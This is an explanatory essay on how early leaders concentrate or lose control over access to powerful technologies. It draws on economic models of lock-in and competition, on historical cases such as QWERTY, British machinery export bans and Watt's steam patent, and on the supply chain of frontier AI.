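# Lock-in and access concentration in transformative technologies: how early leaders shape who can use a powerful technology later

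## What it means to concentrate or lock in access to a technology

The first firm or country to get a powerful technology may decide for decades who else can use it, or it may lose that power within a few years. Both have happened many times. Economists, historians and political scientists have tried to work out which outcome to expect, including who can use the technology ten or fifty years later and on what terms. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the question pressing again because a few companies build the most capable systems and depend on even fewer suppliers.

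Access to a technology is the practical ability to use it, and it is concentrated when a few firms or governments decide who has that ability. Lock-in occurs when an early outcome persists because leaving it has become difficult or impossible. If a firm leads only because it makes the best product, and its customers could easily switch, the market is concentrated but not locked in. If those customers would have to retrain their staff and rebuild their software to leave, the firm can keep them even after a rival makes a better product.

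### Inventing, owning, using and profiting

The British company EMI invented the CT scanner, which builds cross-sectional pictures of the body from X-rays, and introduced it to the United States in 1973. EMI lost its lead in that market within six years and had left the business by the eighth. Companies that entered later took over the sales, so doctors could still get scanners after the inventor had left. The economist David Teece uses this case in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of a 1986 paper, to show that inventing something does not guarantee profiting from it.

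Owning an invention means having a legal right to keep others from using it, but that right is often weaker than it looks. According to Teece, rivals can design around many patents at modest cost, although patents protect new chemical products fairly well.

A right to use something also does not guarantee the ability to use it. Jesse Ribot and Nancy Peluso, who study forests and land, defined access in 2003 as "the ability to benefit from things". Hansen, Myers and Chhotray (2020) explain in *Access revisited* that the word "ability" was central because it covers capital, tools, knowledge and markets as well as legal rights. A person with a valid claim to timber may have no saw and no buyer, while a thief can benefit from timber without any legal right to it. This definition combines use and benefit, but for technologies it helps to separate them, because the wealth a technology creates often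 goes to people other than its users.

Most of the gain from an innovation usually goes to customers. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports economist William Nordhaus's estimate that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the total gains from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He estimated that innovators capture 7% of the gain in the first year, and that their extra profits then erode by 20% a year as patents lapse and imitators arrive. The share varies widely, from weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public, to drugs, where strong patents let producers keep much more. These estimates measure money rather than access, and a firm that earns a small share of its invention's value to society can still turn customers away.

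People can also benefit from a technology they never use. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, describe an AI tool for discovering drugs that a malicious user could use to design toxins. A limited group of researchers could use the tool while everyone who needs the resulting medicines gets them. This is a good argument for some restrictions, but it depends on the chosen group passing the benefits on. Seger and colleagues also observe that if the public wants a dangerous system restricted, more democratic control will mean that fewer people can use it.

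Whole countries can be in a similar position. In its 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, expects that countries with weak AI industries can still adopt the technology and become more productive. But it warns that they will collect little of the profit and will be exposed to foreign suppliers' prices, service failures and export controls.

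### What access consists of

Access to a technology depends on permission, price, quantity and quality, and all four have to be adequate at once. For a home internet connection, the provider has to serve the address and accept the customer, and the household has to be able to afford the monthly bill. The provider may also cap how much data the household can use, and the line may be slow or unreliable. A family that can afford its contract but reaches its data cap by the fifth of the month has little access for the rest of the month.

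A supplier can restrict access without refusing anyone, by raising the price, rationing the supply or selling a worse version. Price alone can also be a misleading measure of access. The OECD brief points out that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, process far more text per task than chatbots do, so a finished task can cost more even as the price per unit of text falls.

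People can have access to a fixed capability, which is what the best system could do at some past date, without having access to the frontier, the best system that exists now. A cheap home internet connection today would have impressed a large company in 1995, but it is far worse than the best connection money can now buy.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, put this distinction into a simple model. Let *i* be the money that a developer spends on computing power to train an AI model, and *p* the performance of the result. At time *t*,

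*p* = *f*ₜ(*i*),

and *f*ₜ(*i*) rises over time for any given *i*, because chips get cheaper and training methods get more efficient. The spending needed to reach a given performance therefore falls, which they call the access effect. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. At the same time, any given budget buys more performance than before, and this is the performance effect.

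In a hypothetical case, a developer with a huge budget reaches a new capability first, one with a moderate budget reaches it later, and an individual with very little money reaches it last. By then the other two have moved well past it. Access to that capability has spread from one developer to all three, but the richest still has the most advanced technology and the individual the least advanced.

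The kind of access that matters depends on the task. By the early 2000s, software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, so a latecomer now misses almost nothing. In stock trading or a lawsuit, the value comes from beating an opponent, so whoever has even a slightly better system may take most of the reward.

Pilz and colleagues' basic model holds budgets constant and gives every developer the same efficiency gains. When the researchers relax both assumptions, the gap widens, because the largest developers have raised their spending faster than others and publish less of what they learn. But the researchers also relax the assumption that people can use only the models they train themselves, since hardly anyone needs to train a frontier model to use one.

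### Where someone can control access

A gatekeeper is a firm or government that decides who may use a technology. It can do this by controlling the knowledge behind the technology, its inputs, the product, complementary assets or the law.

Secrecy works best when a company can sell a product without revealing how to make it. Teece's example is the petrochemical industry, where a licensee may own the plant and hold a valid license but still need a catalyst from the inventor. Chemical analysis of the catalyst does not show how to make it, so keeping the method secret gives the inventor control over an input the plant needs. If the licensee breaks the contract, the inventor can stop supplying the catalyst, and the plant may have to close.

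An input or route is a chokepoint if users cannot easily replace it and few suppliers control it. Both conditions matter, since a dominant supplier has little power if users can easily switch to a substitute. A chokepoint can be cheap, and Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the danger then lies in losing the supply and hardly at all in paying more for it. The argument uses the standard economic result that if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ percent. If a metal accounts for a thousandth of the cost of a chip, a 10% rise in its price adds only about a hundredth of one percent to the chip's cost, but without the metal the chip cannot be made. Gallium is close to this case. China produces nearly all of it, put it under export licensing in 2023, and banned exports to the United States in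 2024.

Control over the product itself depends on how easily people can copy it. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model, the numbers that make the model work, only to researchers and others it approved case by case. Seger and colleagues recount that someone leaked the weights within about a week. A company has much more control if it keeps the product on its own premises and sells only the use of it.

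Complementary assets are what an invention needs before anyone can use or sell it, such as factories, repair shops, distribution networks or, for AI, chips. When an invention is easy to imitate, who profits from it depends heavily on who controls these assets. Some are generic, such as a factory for running shoes, which Teece notes needs little special equipment apart from the molds for the soles. Others serve one purpose, such as the ships and terminals that container shipping required. Whoever owns single-purpose assets can control access to a technology that somebody else invented.

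Laws can restrict access to a technology through patents, licenses and export bans, or widen it through measures such as compulsory licensing, in which a government requires a patent holder to let others use an invention. Laws also let governments use chokepoints they do not own. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, studied networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs, and found that a state with authority over a hub can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. To use a hub this way, a state also needs domestic institutions that can order the exclusion. The United States and its allies could exclude a country from the messaging system that banks use for international payments. The United States had no comparable power to exclude a country from the internet because it lacked such institutions, even though much of the network's traffic passed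 within its reach.

A company can control the supply of a technology without having the final say over who can buy it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the chip trade. At the end of 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, planned to spend about $14 billion on chips from the American designer Nvidia during 2026, provided that Nvidia was allowed to sell its H200 chips in China. ByteDance had the money and Nvidia wanted to sell, but they still needed a government's permission.

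### How frontier AI reaches a user

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their supply begins with chips, which some companies design and others manufacture, using specialized machines and materials from other suppliers. As the OECD described the chain in 2025, the chips then go into server racks, data center operators house, power and connect the racks, and cloud providers sell access to the computing power.

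A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google uses large numbers of these chips to train a model. Training feeds the model a great deal of text and other data and adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until its predictions are good. For most frontier models, the weights then stay on computers that the developer owns or rents, and users don't get a copy. Instead, a person types a question into an app, or a business connects its own software to the model through an interface called an API. The question goes to a data center, where chips compute an answer and send it back.

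The developer can therefore change any part of access from one day to the next, by closing an account, raising the price, limiting the number of requests or replacing the model. In a small-scale example of lock-in, hundreds of applications faced costly changes when OpenAI altered the connections to its GPT-3.5 model, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), a commentary that argues for stronger competition policy. The developer can also offer tiered access, giving vetted users a more capable or less restricted version than the public gets. The OECD brief lists selective access to the most capable models among the ways large established firms could gain an advantage.

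Actual supply chains are more complicated than this. A cloud provider may also train models and sell apps, and so compete with its own customers. In one entry in Cen and colleagues' dataset, ByteDance gets access to OpenAI's models through a license from Microsoft's cloud service. A user in that position depends on the developer, the cloud company and the chipmaker, and on the governments with authority over each of them. Suppliers are fewest near the beginning of the chain, among chipmakers and mineral refiners.

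An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The International AI Safety Report (2025) estimates that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed models in late 2025. Once people have copied the weights, the developer cannot take them back or monitor their use. A downloaded model therefore gives lasting access to a fixed capability.

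Publishing a model's weights gives people permission to use it, but not the hardware to run it. According to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, on one's own machines in early 2025 took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, even in compressed form. At about $25,000 each, the chips came to $200,000 before the servers. Much smaller models ran on a personal computer, with some loss of quality, and renting machines or paying a hosting company avoided the upfront cost. The price, quantity and quality of the access people get still depend on who has chips.

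### The kinds of evidence and their weaknesses

No single method can follow a technology from its first owner to its last user, so each kind of evidence covers only part of that path. Economic models show how a lead could reinforce itself or fade, and their reasoning is easy to check. However, their conclusions depend on their assumptions. In the model of training budgets, for example, the gap grows if the richest developer is assumed to increase its spending.

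Case histories supply detail that models leave out, but writers choose them in hindsight. Teece groups EMI with Bowmar, which introduced the pocket calculator and went out of business, and de Havilland, whose Comet jet flew passengers before Boeing's 707. These cases show that pioneers can lose, but not how often they do, because he picked them knowing how they ended. Writers can also judge an outcome too early. In the same chapter, written in the 1980s, Teece suggested that IBM might have "irreversibly eclipsed" Apple in personal computers, but IBM sold its personal computer business in 2005.

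A natural experiment is an outside event that changes access for some cases but not for similar ones, so researchers can compare the two. For example, a court might open one company's patents but not a rival's. Natural experiments provide the best available evidence of cause and effect, but each result applies to one industry, in one country, under one set of laws. Data on many countries provide a broader view, because researchers can use them to measure adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. But a country can adopt a technology late because it is poor or at war, as well as because someone withheld the technology, and the date of first use does not show how many people could afford it.

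Measurements of the AI industry are the most directly relevant evidence here, but they cover the shortest period. The dataset of Cen and colleagues draws on more than 13,000 public documents and covers about 9,700 organizations, but it starts in November 2022. It omits confidential deals and has the most data on large developers and from English-language sources. Four years of such data can show who depends on whom today, but they are weak evidence about who will have access in 2075. The restrictions that companies and governments placed on frontier models in 2026 have an even shorter record.

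## Economic models of why an early lead lasts or fades

In some industries, a lead tends to shrink by itself. As a country builds more hydroelectric dams, it uses up the best sites, so each new dam costs more than the last and other sources of power become the better choice. Other technologies have increasing returns, meaning they gain more from each further user or unit produced. A telephone is worth more to its owner as more people get one, and engineers learn how to improve an aircraft by watching how it performs in service. A lead in such a technology can reinforce itself, and in the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur worked out when it becomes irreversible.

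### Arthur's model of competing technologies

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a market in which each technology improves as more people adopt it. In the simplest version, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Users arrive one at a time, choose whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. Some users naturally prefer A, and the rest naturally prefer B.

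Suppose that type R users value A at 10 and B at 6, while type S users value A at 6 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value for the next person to arrive. If *a* people have already chosen A and *b* people have chosen B, a type S user will choose A only when

6 + *a* > 10 + *b*, which means *a* − *b* > 4.

As long as neither technology leads by more than 4, all users pick their favorite (including when the two are tied in value). A's lead then grows by one whenever an R user arrives and shrinks by one whenever an S user arrives. But once A leads by 5, S users choose A too, so B never gets another user. The same happens in reverse if B gets 5 ahead.

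If the two types arrive at random in equal numbers, A's lead moves up and down like a gambler's winnings on a series of coin tosses, until it reaches +5 or −5. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that A wins when its lead is *x*. Since the next user is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one,

*P*(*x*) = ½*P*(*x* + 1) + ½*P*(*x* − 1), with *P*(5) = 1 and *P*(−5) = 0.

The solution is a straight line, *P*(*x*) = (*x* + 5)/10. When neither technology is ahead, each has a 0.5 probability of becoming locked in, and lock-in takes 25 users on average. If A leads by 3, the probability of lock-in to A is 0.8.

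An observer who knew everyone's tastes could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one, because that depends on who happens to arrive first. The result also depends on how strong the increasing returns are. If each adopter adds only 0.1 to a technology's value, S users don't switch to A until its lead exceeds 40, and the same lead of 3 gives A a probability of only about 0.54. If adopters make a technology less attractive, as with dam sites, users move toward whichever technology is behind and the market splits about evenly. In an earlier version of the work, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) adds that two technologies can also share a market if the benefits of further adoption eventually run out.

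The longer a government waits to reverse the outcome, the larger the subsidy it needs. When A leads by 5, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 per user brings S users back to B. After another hundred people choose A, the subsidy has to exceed 101. Arthur warns that small subsidies to the losing technology will fail, while large ones may drive out the winner, so a government that wants both to survive has little room for error.

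The model leaves out prices and strategy because Arthur assumes that both technologies are unowned and open to everyone. It can therefore explain how a society gets stuck with a technology, but not how a firm comes to control who can use it. Arthur's own example is the side of the road people drive on. A country may be locked in to driving on the right, but nobody can charge drivers for using that side or stop them from using it.

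### The dispute over the typewriter keyboard

The best-known historical case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys by trial and error to make the metal typebars jam less often. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival companies soon sold typewriters that had no typebars to jam and, in David's view, more sensible keyboards. The industry still settled on QWERTY by the mid-1890s.

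In David's explanation, typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, and offices wanted the layout that most typists knew, so QWERTY became cheaper to use as it spread. Typists also found it hard to unlearn a layout, while manufacturers could change the keys cheaply, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. David concluded that the market had standardized on the wrong system. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists retrained on August Dvorak's rival layout, patented in the 1930s, and gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

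The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and, for a general audience, in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). In the Navy study, 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak keyboards became 75% faster, while 18 who got more training on QWERTY became 28% faster. But the study measured the two gains differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, but used the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Averaging the starting speed alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

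Liebowitz and Margolis put more weight on a 1950s test for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. Ten typists needed well over 25 four-hour days of training to get back to their old speed on the new keyboard. With further practice, they improved more slowly than ten matched typists who trained on QWERTY. The study was better controlled than the Navy's, but twenty typists is a small sample for settling the question.

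*Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay, 2011) defends David with figures that his critics had cited. Three ergonomic studies found Dvorak 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster than QWERTY, which Liebowitz and Margolis read as no clear advantage. Kay replies that in ordinary competition even a small advantage should win unless something blocks it. Retraining time may be enough to explain why Dvorak didn't win. If retraining takes 100 hours and makes a typist 5% faster, the typist needs about 2,000 hours of typing, or roughly a year of full-time work, to recover the time. A professional might accept that, but someone who types for an hour a day would wait more than five years.

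QWERTY has clearly lasted, and switching to another layout is hard for anyone who already knows it, but the evidence that the world loses much by keeping it is weak. This distinction between persistence and loss matters less for access, since anyone can make or buy a QWERTY keyboard. David called the QWERTY story an illustration and left open how much of the economy works this way.

### When lock-in is a mistake

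Much of the quarrel is about what lock-in is supposed to prove. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis sort cases of path dependence, in which early events control later outcomes, into three degrees:

- **First-degree:** an early choice persists, but it does no harm. A factory may keep the same power system for decades because its owner correctly foresaw that it would be adequate.
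- **Second-degree:** the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- **Third-degree:** people knew, or know now, of a better option that they could feasibly reach, and they still fail to take it.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that durable choices and honest mistakes are common, but they doubt that many avoidable mistakes last, because someone who knows of a better technology can make money by getting people to switch. In one of Arthur's examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and B only 4, but B improves faster and eventually becomes more valuable. If users look only at what they would get today, they all choose A. But a company that owns B can pay the first users to adopt it and recover the money from later ones. Since B creates more value in a large market, its owner can afford to outspend the owner of A.

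Liebowitz and Margolis's main historical example is the home video recorder. Sony introduced its Betamax format in 1975 and had the US market almost to itself for nearly two years. People could swap tapes only with owners of the same format, so Sony's lead should have attracted more buyers. In the summer of 1977, RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format, which could record for four hours against Betamax's two, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the two formats were technically close and that VHS won because buyers wanted longer recordings, although people often cite the contest as a victory for the worse product.

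Laboratory experiments give some support to both sides. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had people choose repeatedly between a better and a worse platform, both of which became more useful as more people joined. According to Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), the group never got stuck on the worse platform in sixty runs, even when that platform had a head start.

Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with Norwegian students and got a similar result. Each market had four players, two of each type, comparable to buyers and sellers. They then raised a single payoff from 13 to 24 points, the one earned by a player who was on the worse platform with both players of the opposite type and no competitor. The better platform's share fell below 30% in the last ten rounds, whereas under the original payoffs it had stayed above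 80% once players had settled down. Standard theory predicted no change, because the new payoff didn't alter anyone's best response to what the others were doing. Heggedal and Helland also found that a head start for the worse platform made people less likely to move to the better one. These markets were tiny, but they show that people's ability to escape a bad standard can depend on details that standard theory treats as irrelevant.

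Relying on owners to break a lock-in may give the market the better technology, but it may also leave one company in control of who can use it. A company that pays early users to adopt its technology expects to earn the money back from later users, and it can do so only if it controls their access.

### Why the inventor often gains less than others

The owner of a technology may still have little power if the technology depends on something another company owns. Teece explains losses like EMI's by how easily others can copy the invention and who controls the complementary assets.

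Suppose that a new medical device sells for $100 and costs $40 to make, deliver and maintain, which leaves $60 to divide. If five companies can copy the design but only one other company has technicians near every hospital, the five compete for its services by offering it better terms until it gets most of the $60. If instead a strong patent protects the design and five companies have technicians, the inventor can choose among them and keeps most of the $60. If the patent is strong and only one company has technicians, the inventor and that company have to bargain over the money.

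EMI was close to the first of these situations. Hospitals needed training and servicing for a complicated machine, and EMI was much less able to provide them than the established medical equipment companies that copied its machine. According to the handbook chapter *Appropriability and Firm Strategy*, Teece wrote his 1986 paper to find out how companies that enter a market second or third can do better than the inventor. A late entrant can do so if it already has assets the inventor lacks, such as the capacity to provide training and servicing.

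When a design leaks or a patent expires, other companies can supply the product only if they can also get the complementary assets. If one company controls those assets, it may replace the innovator as the company that decides who can use the product.

Christian Catalini, a research scientist at MIT, applies the argument to AI in an opinion piece. He considers AI models hard to protect and easy to learn from, so he expects much of the profit to go to whoever owns scarce complements such as chips, data centers, private data and customer relationships. He expects hardware shortages to ease eventually because high prices attract investment in new capacity. But AI developers can acquire complementary assets too, and Catalini notes that they are moving into chips and industry-specific software. Readers can use Teece's framework to identify which assets to watch, but not to predict who will own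 them in ten years.

### Who makes the next invention

A company that leads today can still lose its lead when the technology next improves. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) why a monopolist may be willing to pay more for a new invention than any newcomer would.

Suppose that a monopolist earns $100 million a year, and that a patent on a substitute for its product is within reach. If a newcomer gets the patent, the two companies will compete and prices will fall. The old monopolist will then earn $40 million a year and the newcomer $30 million. The patent is therefore worth $30 million a year to the newcomer. To the monopolist it is worth $60 million, because that is how much it would lose by letting the newcomer have it. More generally, the monopolist outbids the newcomer whenever

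monopoly profit − its profit under competition > the newcomer's profit.

This usually holds, because competition passes some of the profit to customers, so two rivals earn less in total than one monopolist. Gilbert and Newbery point out that the monopolist may leave the patent unused, neither selling the invention nor licensing it to anyone. The public then has no access to the new product and keeps paying the monopoly price for the old one.

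Jennifer Reinganum reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983). In her model, companies don't know when their research will succeed. Spending more raises the chance of a discovery in any given month, but either company could make it first.

When a monopolist and a challenger race to develop an invention so good that the winner takes the entire market, the challenger spends more on research and is more likely to win. The monopolist holds back because its own success would destroy the profits it still collects from its old product. For example, if winning is worth $150 million to either company, being in the race might be worth $80 million to the monopolist because of those profits, even after allowing for the risk of defeat, but only $30 million to the challenger. Immediate success would then add $70 million to the monopolist's position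 and $120 million to the challenger's.

The two models differ on whether the highest spender is certain to get the invention. Gilbert and Newbery assume so, as in an auction, while Reinganum assumes that spending only improves the odds. Her result also depends on the invention being large. If it is a small improvement and the old product would remain competitive, the monopolist may again spend more than its rival to avoid sharing the market.

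Both situations can arise in the same industry. A leading company can buy an existing patent or startup in something close to an auction, but it can't buy a breakthrough that nobody has made yet. It may therefore be good at absorbing known rivals and still lose to one it didn't foresee. Merger rules matter for access because they determine whether the leader may bid at all.

### Raising rivals' costs

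A company can also protect its lead by raising its competitors' costs, a strategy Steven Salop and David Scheffman described in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Selling below cost to drive out a competitor means losing money now in the hope of earning it back later, but raising a competitor's costs can be profitable immediately. The competitor doesn't have to go out of business, only to sell less or charge more. The strategy can be profitable even if it raises the leader's own costs, as long as the market price rises by more than the leader's cost per unit does.

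One way to do this is through a complementary asset. Catalini recounts how the Pennsylvania Railroad, then the world's largest freight carrier, fought John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil in 1877 after an affiliate of the railroad moved into oil refining. Standard Oil, which supplied most of the railroad's oil traffic, took its business to other lines. The railroad lost, and the affiliate's assets went to Standard Oil. Within months the railroad was paying Standard Oil 20 cents for each barrel of crude it carried, including barrels from Standard Oil's competitors.

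Regulation can have a similar effect if complying with it costs every company the same amount. Suppose three companies sell a product for $20 a unit, and each unit costs them $17. A new rule then requires each company to spend $10 million a year on tests and paperwork.

| Units sold per year | Profit before the rule | Compliance cost per unit | Profit after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $300 million | $0.10 | $290 million |
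| 10 million | $30 million | $1 | $20 million |
| 1 million | $3 million | $10 | −$7 million |

The smallest company now loses money and leaves the market. If the price then rises by 50 cents and the other two sell as much as before, the largest company earns $340 million, $40 million more than before the rule. The middle company earns $25 million, $5 million less than before. The largest company therefore has a reason to support the rule even though it pays the same amount as the others.

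The rule may still be a good one. If the product can injure people, the tests may be worth far more than the 50 cents that customers pay for them, and the smallest company may have been the least careful. We also can't tell from the arithmetic why the largest company supports the rule, because it would gain just as much if it sincerely wanted safer products. But the design of the rule makes a large difference. The smallest company could stay in business if the rule instead charged 10 cents per unit, which would cost it $100,000, or if it exempted companies below a certain size. An exemption would leave that company's products untested, though, which is a serious drawback if a small company can do as much damage as a large one.

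Catalini argues that if regulators set a very high bar for AI compliance, they will favor developers large enough to pay for big legal, policy and safety staffs. He adds that the safety concerns may still be sincere. Researchers have measured how much particular rules favor large companies in several industries outside AI.

### From the models to measurement

Together, the models predict that a lead will last longest where a technology keeps getting more valuable as more people use it, the leader owns something others can't replace, and the next improvements are small or predictable enough for the leader to buy. A lead should fade sooner where copying is easy and the next large advance could come from anyone. Companies often face a mix of these conditions. For example, an AI developer might have customers who find it hard to leave, but still depend on another company's chips and face a research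 race it can't be sure of winning by spending more.

The models do not predict when a lead will become locked in or fade. In Arthur's example, lock-in takes 25 users on average, but those users could arrive in an afternoon or over thirty years. A forecast based on the example would require measuring how much each new user adds to a technology's value, whether that benefit levels off, and how much it costs to switch. Teece's argument depends mainly on how many companies could supply the complementary asset and how long it would take to build another such asset. The models of invention depend on how closely research spending predicts success, which is hard to know before the research is done. None of these models covers a technology that speeds up its own improvement, though some growth models of AI do.

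These models also focus more on sales and profits than on access. A monopolist with captive customers may still serve nearly everyone at a modest price, as a regulated electricity company does, while ten competing companies may all charge more than a poor household can afford. A high market share shows which company could restrict access, but finding out whether it did requires records of prices, quantities supplied, and customers turned away.

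## Case histories of commercial and imperial control: machinery, steam engines, telegraph cables and telephones

Historians have found records of who controlled several older technologies, what users paid and whom the owners refused. Four of the best-known cases span the early eighteenth to the early twentieth century. Britain tried to keep textile machinery at home by law, and James Watt held a patent on an improved steam engine. British companies owned most of the world's undersea telegraph cables. In the United States, the Bell company owned the telephone patents and later the largest telephone network.

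### Keeping textile machinery in Britain

From 1718, British law punished people who recruited skilled workers for jobs abroad. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists eight restrictive laws that Parliament passed for the textile trades alone between 1695 and 1786. In 1786 Parliament also banned exports of equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods. A notice in The Gazette, the government's official journal, warned that the penalties covered models and plans as well as machines. The penalties applied to ship captains who took such goods abroad and to customs officers who let them through.

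The British government feared that foreign factories would use British machines to compete with British factories. In *On the Exportation of Machinery*, the mathematician Charles Babbage objected that the export ban sacrificed the interests of the people who made machines to those of the people who used them.

Customs officers could rarely enforce these laws. Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a short commentary on Jeremy's research. British officials abroad seldom identified offenders. An energetic consul in Philadelphia was an exception, and he once carried his reports to a British ship himself so that American merchants couldn't intercept them.

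Skilled workers could also take their knowledge with them. Jeremy quotes a January 1817 letter from Samuel Mearbeck, who had reached Boston with his cutlery tools. American customs officers asked him how he had left England without swearing a false oath. He replied with a joke from a satirical poem about who is to blame for false oaths. The officers laughed and asked him to repeat it so they could write it down.

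In 1824 the British Parliament let skilled workers emigrate but kept the ban on exporting much of the machinery they built. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that a member of the House of Commons asked the next year why Britain should keep machines at home when the workers who could build them were free to leave. One compromise was to let the Board of Trade, a government department, license some exports case by case. Hansard also records another speaker's warning that this would inundate the Board with applications. The Board nevertheless ruled on applications until Parliament lifted the ban in 1843.

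By then the policy had few defenders outside the factories it protected. In 1826 a member had complained, according to Hansard, that England could supply the whole world with machinery, but its best machine makers were emigrating to build it elsewhere. Jeremy concludes that the bans became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite the ingenuity of the officials who administered them.

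The technology spread while the bans were still in force. France kept hiring British workers and acquiring British machines throughout the eighteenth century, according to *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*. The economist Joshua Rosenbloom reports that the United States was a minor producer of cotton textiles in 1800 and the second largest in the world by mid-century. American engineers also went well beyond copying British designs and led the development of ring spinning.

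In a later paper, *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry*, Jeremy finds that the spread of cotton technology between Britain, France and the United States depended heavily on migrant workers. He considers secretiveness the greatest barrier to its spread around the world. Factory owners who kept strangers away from their machines may therefore have done more to protect Britain's lead than Parliament's bans did. The bans may still have delayed foreign competitors by some years, and even a short delay could have been valuable to British mills. Nobody can measure that delay directly, because we can't observe how the technology would have spread without the bans.

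### Watt's patent and the Cornish engines

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine, developed by 1712, could pump water out of mines but wasted coal because it heated and cooled the same cylinder at every stroke. In 1769 James Watt patented a separate condenser, a chamber where the steam could cool while the cylinder stayed hot. Parliament extended the patent to 1800, and Watt went into business with a wealthy manufacturer, Matthew Boulton.

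Engineers compared engines by their "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot with a bushel of coal. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) puts the best Newcomen engines at 7 to 10 million. Watt's reached 18 million at first and later 26 million. The savings in coal mattered most in Cornwall, where copper and tin mines had to ship in coal from Wales. Boulton and Watt put up 49 pumping engines there between 1777 and 1801.

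Mines paid for most of the parts and the building, and then paid Boulton and Watt a yearly royalty:

royalty = ⅓ × (cost of coal for a Newcomen engine doing the same work − cost of coal for the Watt engine).

Suppose a mine spends £3,000 a year on coal with a Newcomen engine with a duty of 9 million. A Watt engine with a duty of 18 million does the same work with £1,500 of coal. The royalty is £500, so the mine pays £2,000 in all and saves £1,000 a year. Without the patent, it would pay only £1,500.

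Mine owners could therefore use the best engine and still be better off, but they resented the royalty, partly because it was highest in winter, when they had the most water to pump and produced the least ore. The patent was a bigger obstacle for rival engine builders. Jonathan Hornblower developed a two-cylinder engine in 1781, but Nuvolari writes that Boulton and Watt refused to license their invention and obstructed Hornblower's work. Some mine owners hired local engineers to build unlicensed engines and challenged the patent in court. Boulton and Watt won in 1799, a year before the patent expired, but never received another steam engine order from a Cornish mine.

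Economists still disagree about how much Watt's patent held back steam power. Michele Boldrin and David Levine, quoted in Reason's *Steam Engine Time Delay*, say that few engines were built before 1800 and that many innovations appeared right after the patent expired. They infer that Watt's competitors had been waiting for it to expire. *Intellectual Steam* (Organizations and Markets, 2010) reports their estimate that Watt's patents and legal tactics delayed the industrial revolution by about two decades.

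Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, agree that high-pressure steam engines came only after 1800, but they blame factors other than Watt's patent, including a widespread belief that such engines were too dangerous. They suggest that the patent may even have sped up the engines' development, because it gave the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick a reason to look for a design without Watt's condenser. In *Intellectual Steam*, they also argue that a British patent of the time could cover only a specific device, such as the condenser, and not a general idea. Nuvolari reads the patent much more broadly, as covering any engine that used steam to do the work.

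The two sides also disagree about how Boulton and Watt behaved. *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?*, a book chapter based on new archival material, describes them as reluctant to sue and ultimately willing to license. This is hard to reconcile with Hornblower's experience, unless Boulton and Watt became more flexible later or treated customers better than they treated rivals.

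Cornwall's experience after 1800 doesn't fit either account neatly. Mine owners no longer had to pay royalties once the patent expired, but they neglected their engines for about a decade, which suggests that the patent was not the only obstacle to improvement. In 1811 a group of mine managers started *Lean's Engine Reporter*, a monthly report on the design and performance of each engine. Trevithick built a high-pressure pumping engine at about the same time and let anyone copy it. An engineer writing in 1844 estimated that small changes since 1821 had raised the average duty from 28 million to over 50 million, and that of the best engines from 47 million to over 100 million.

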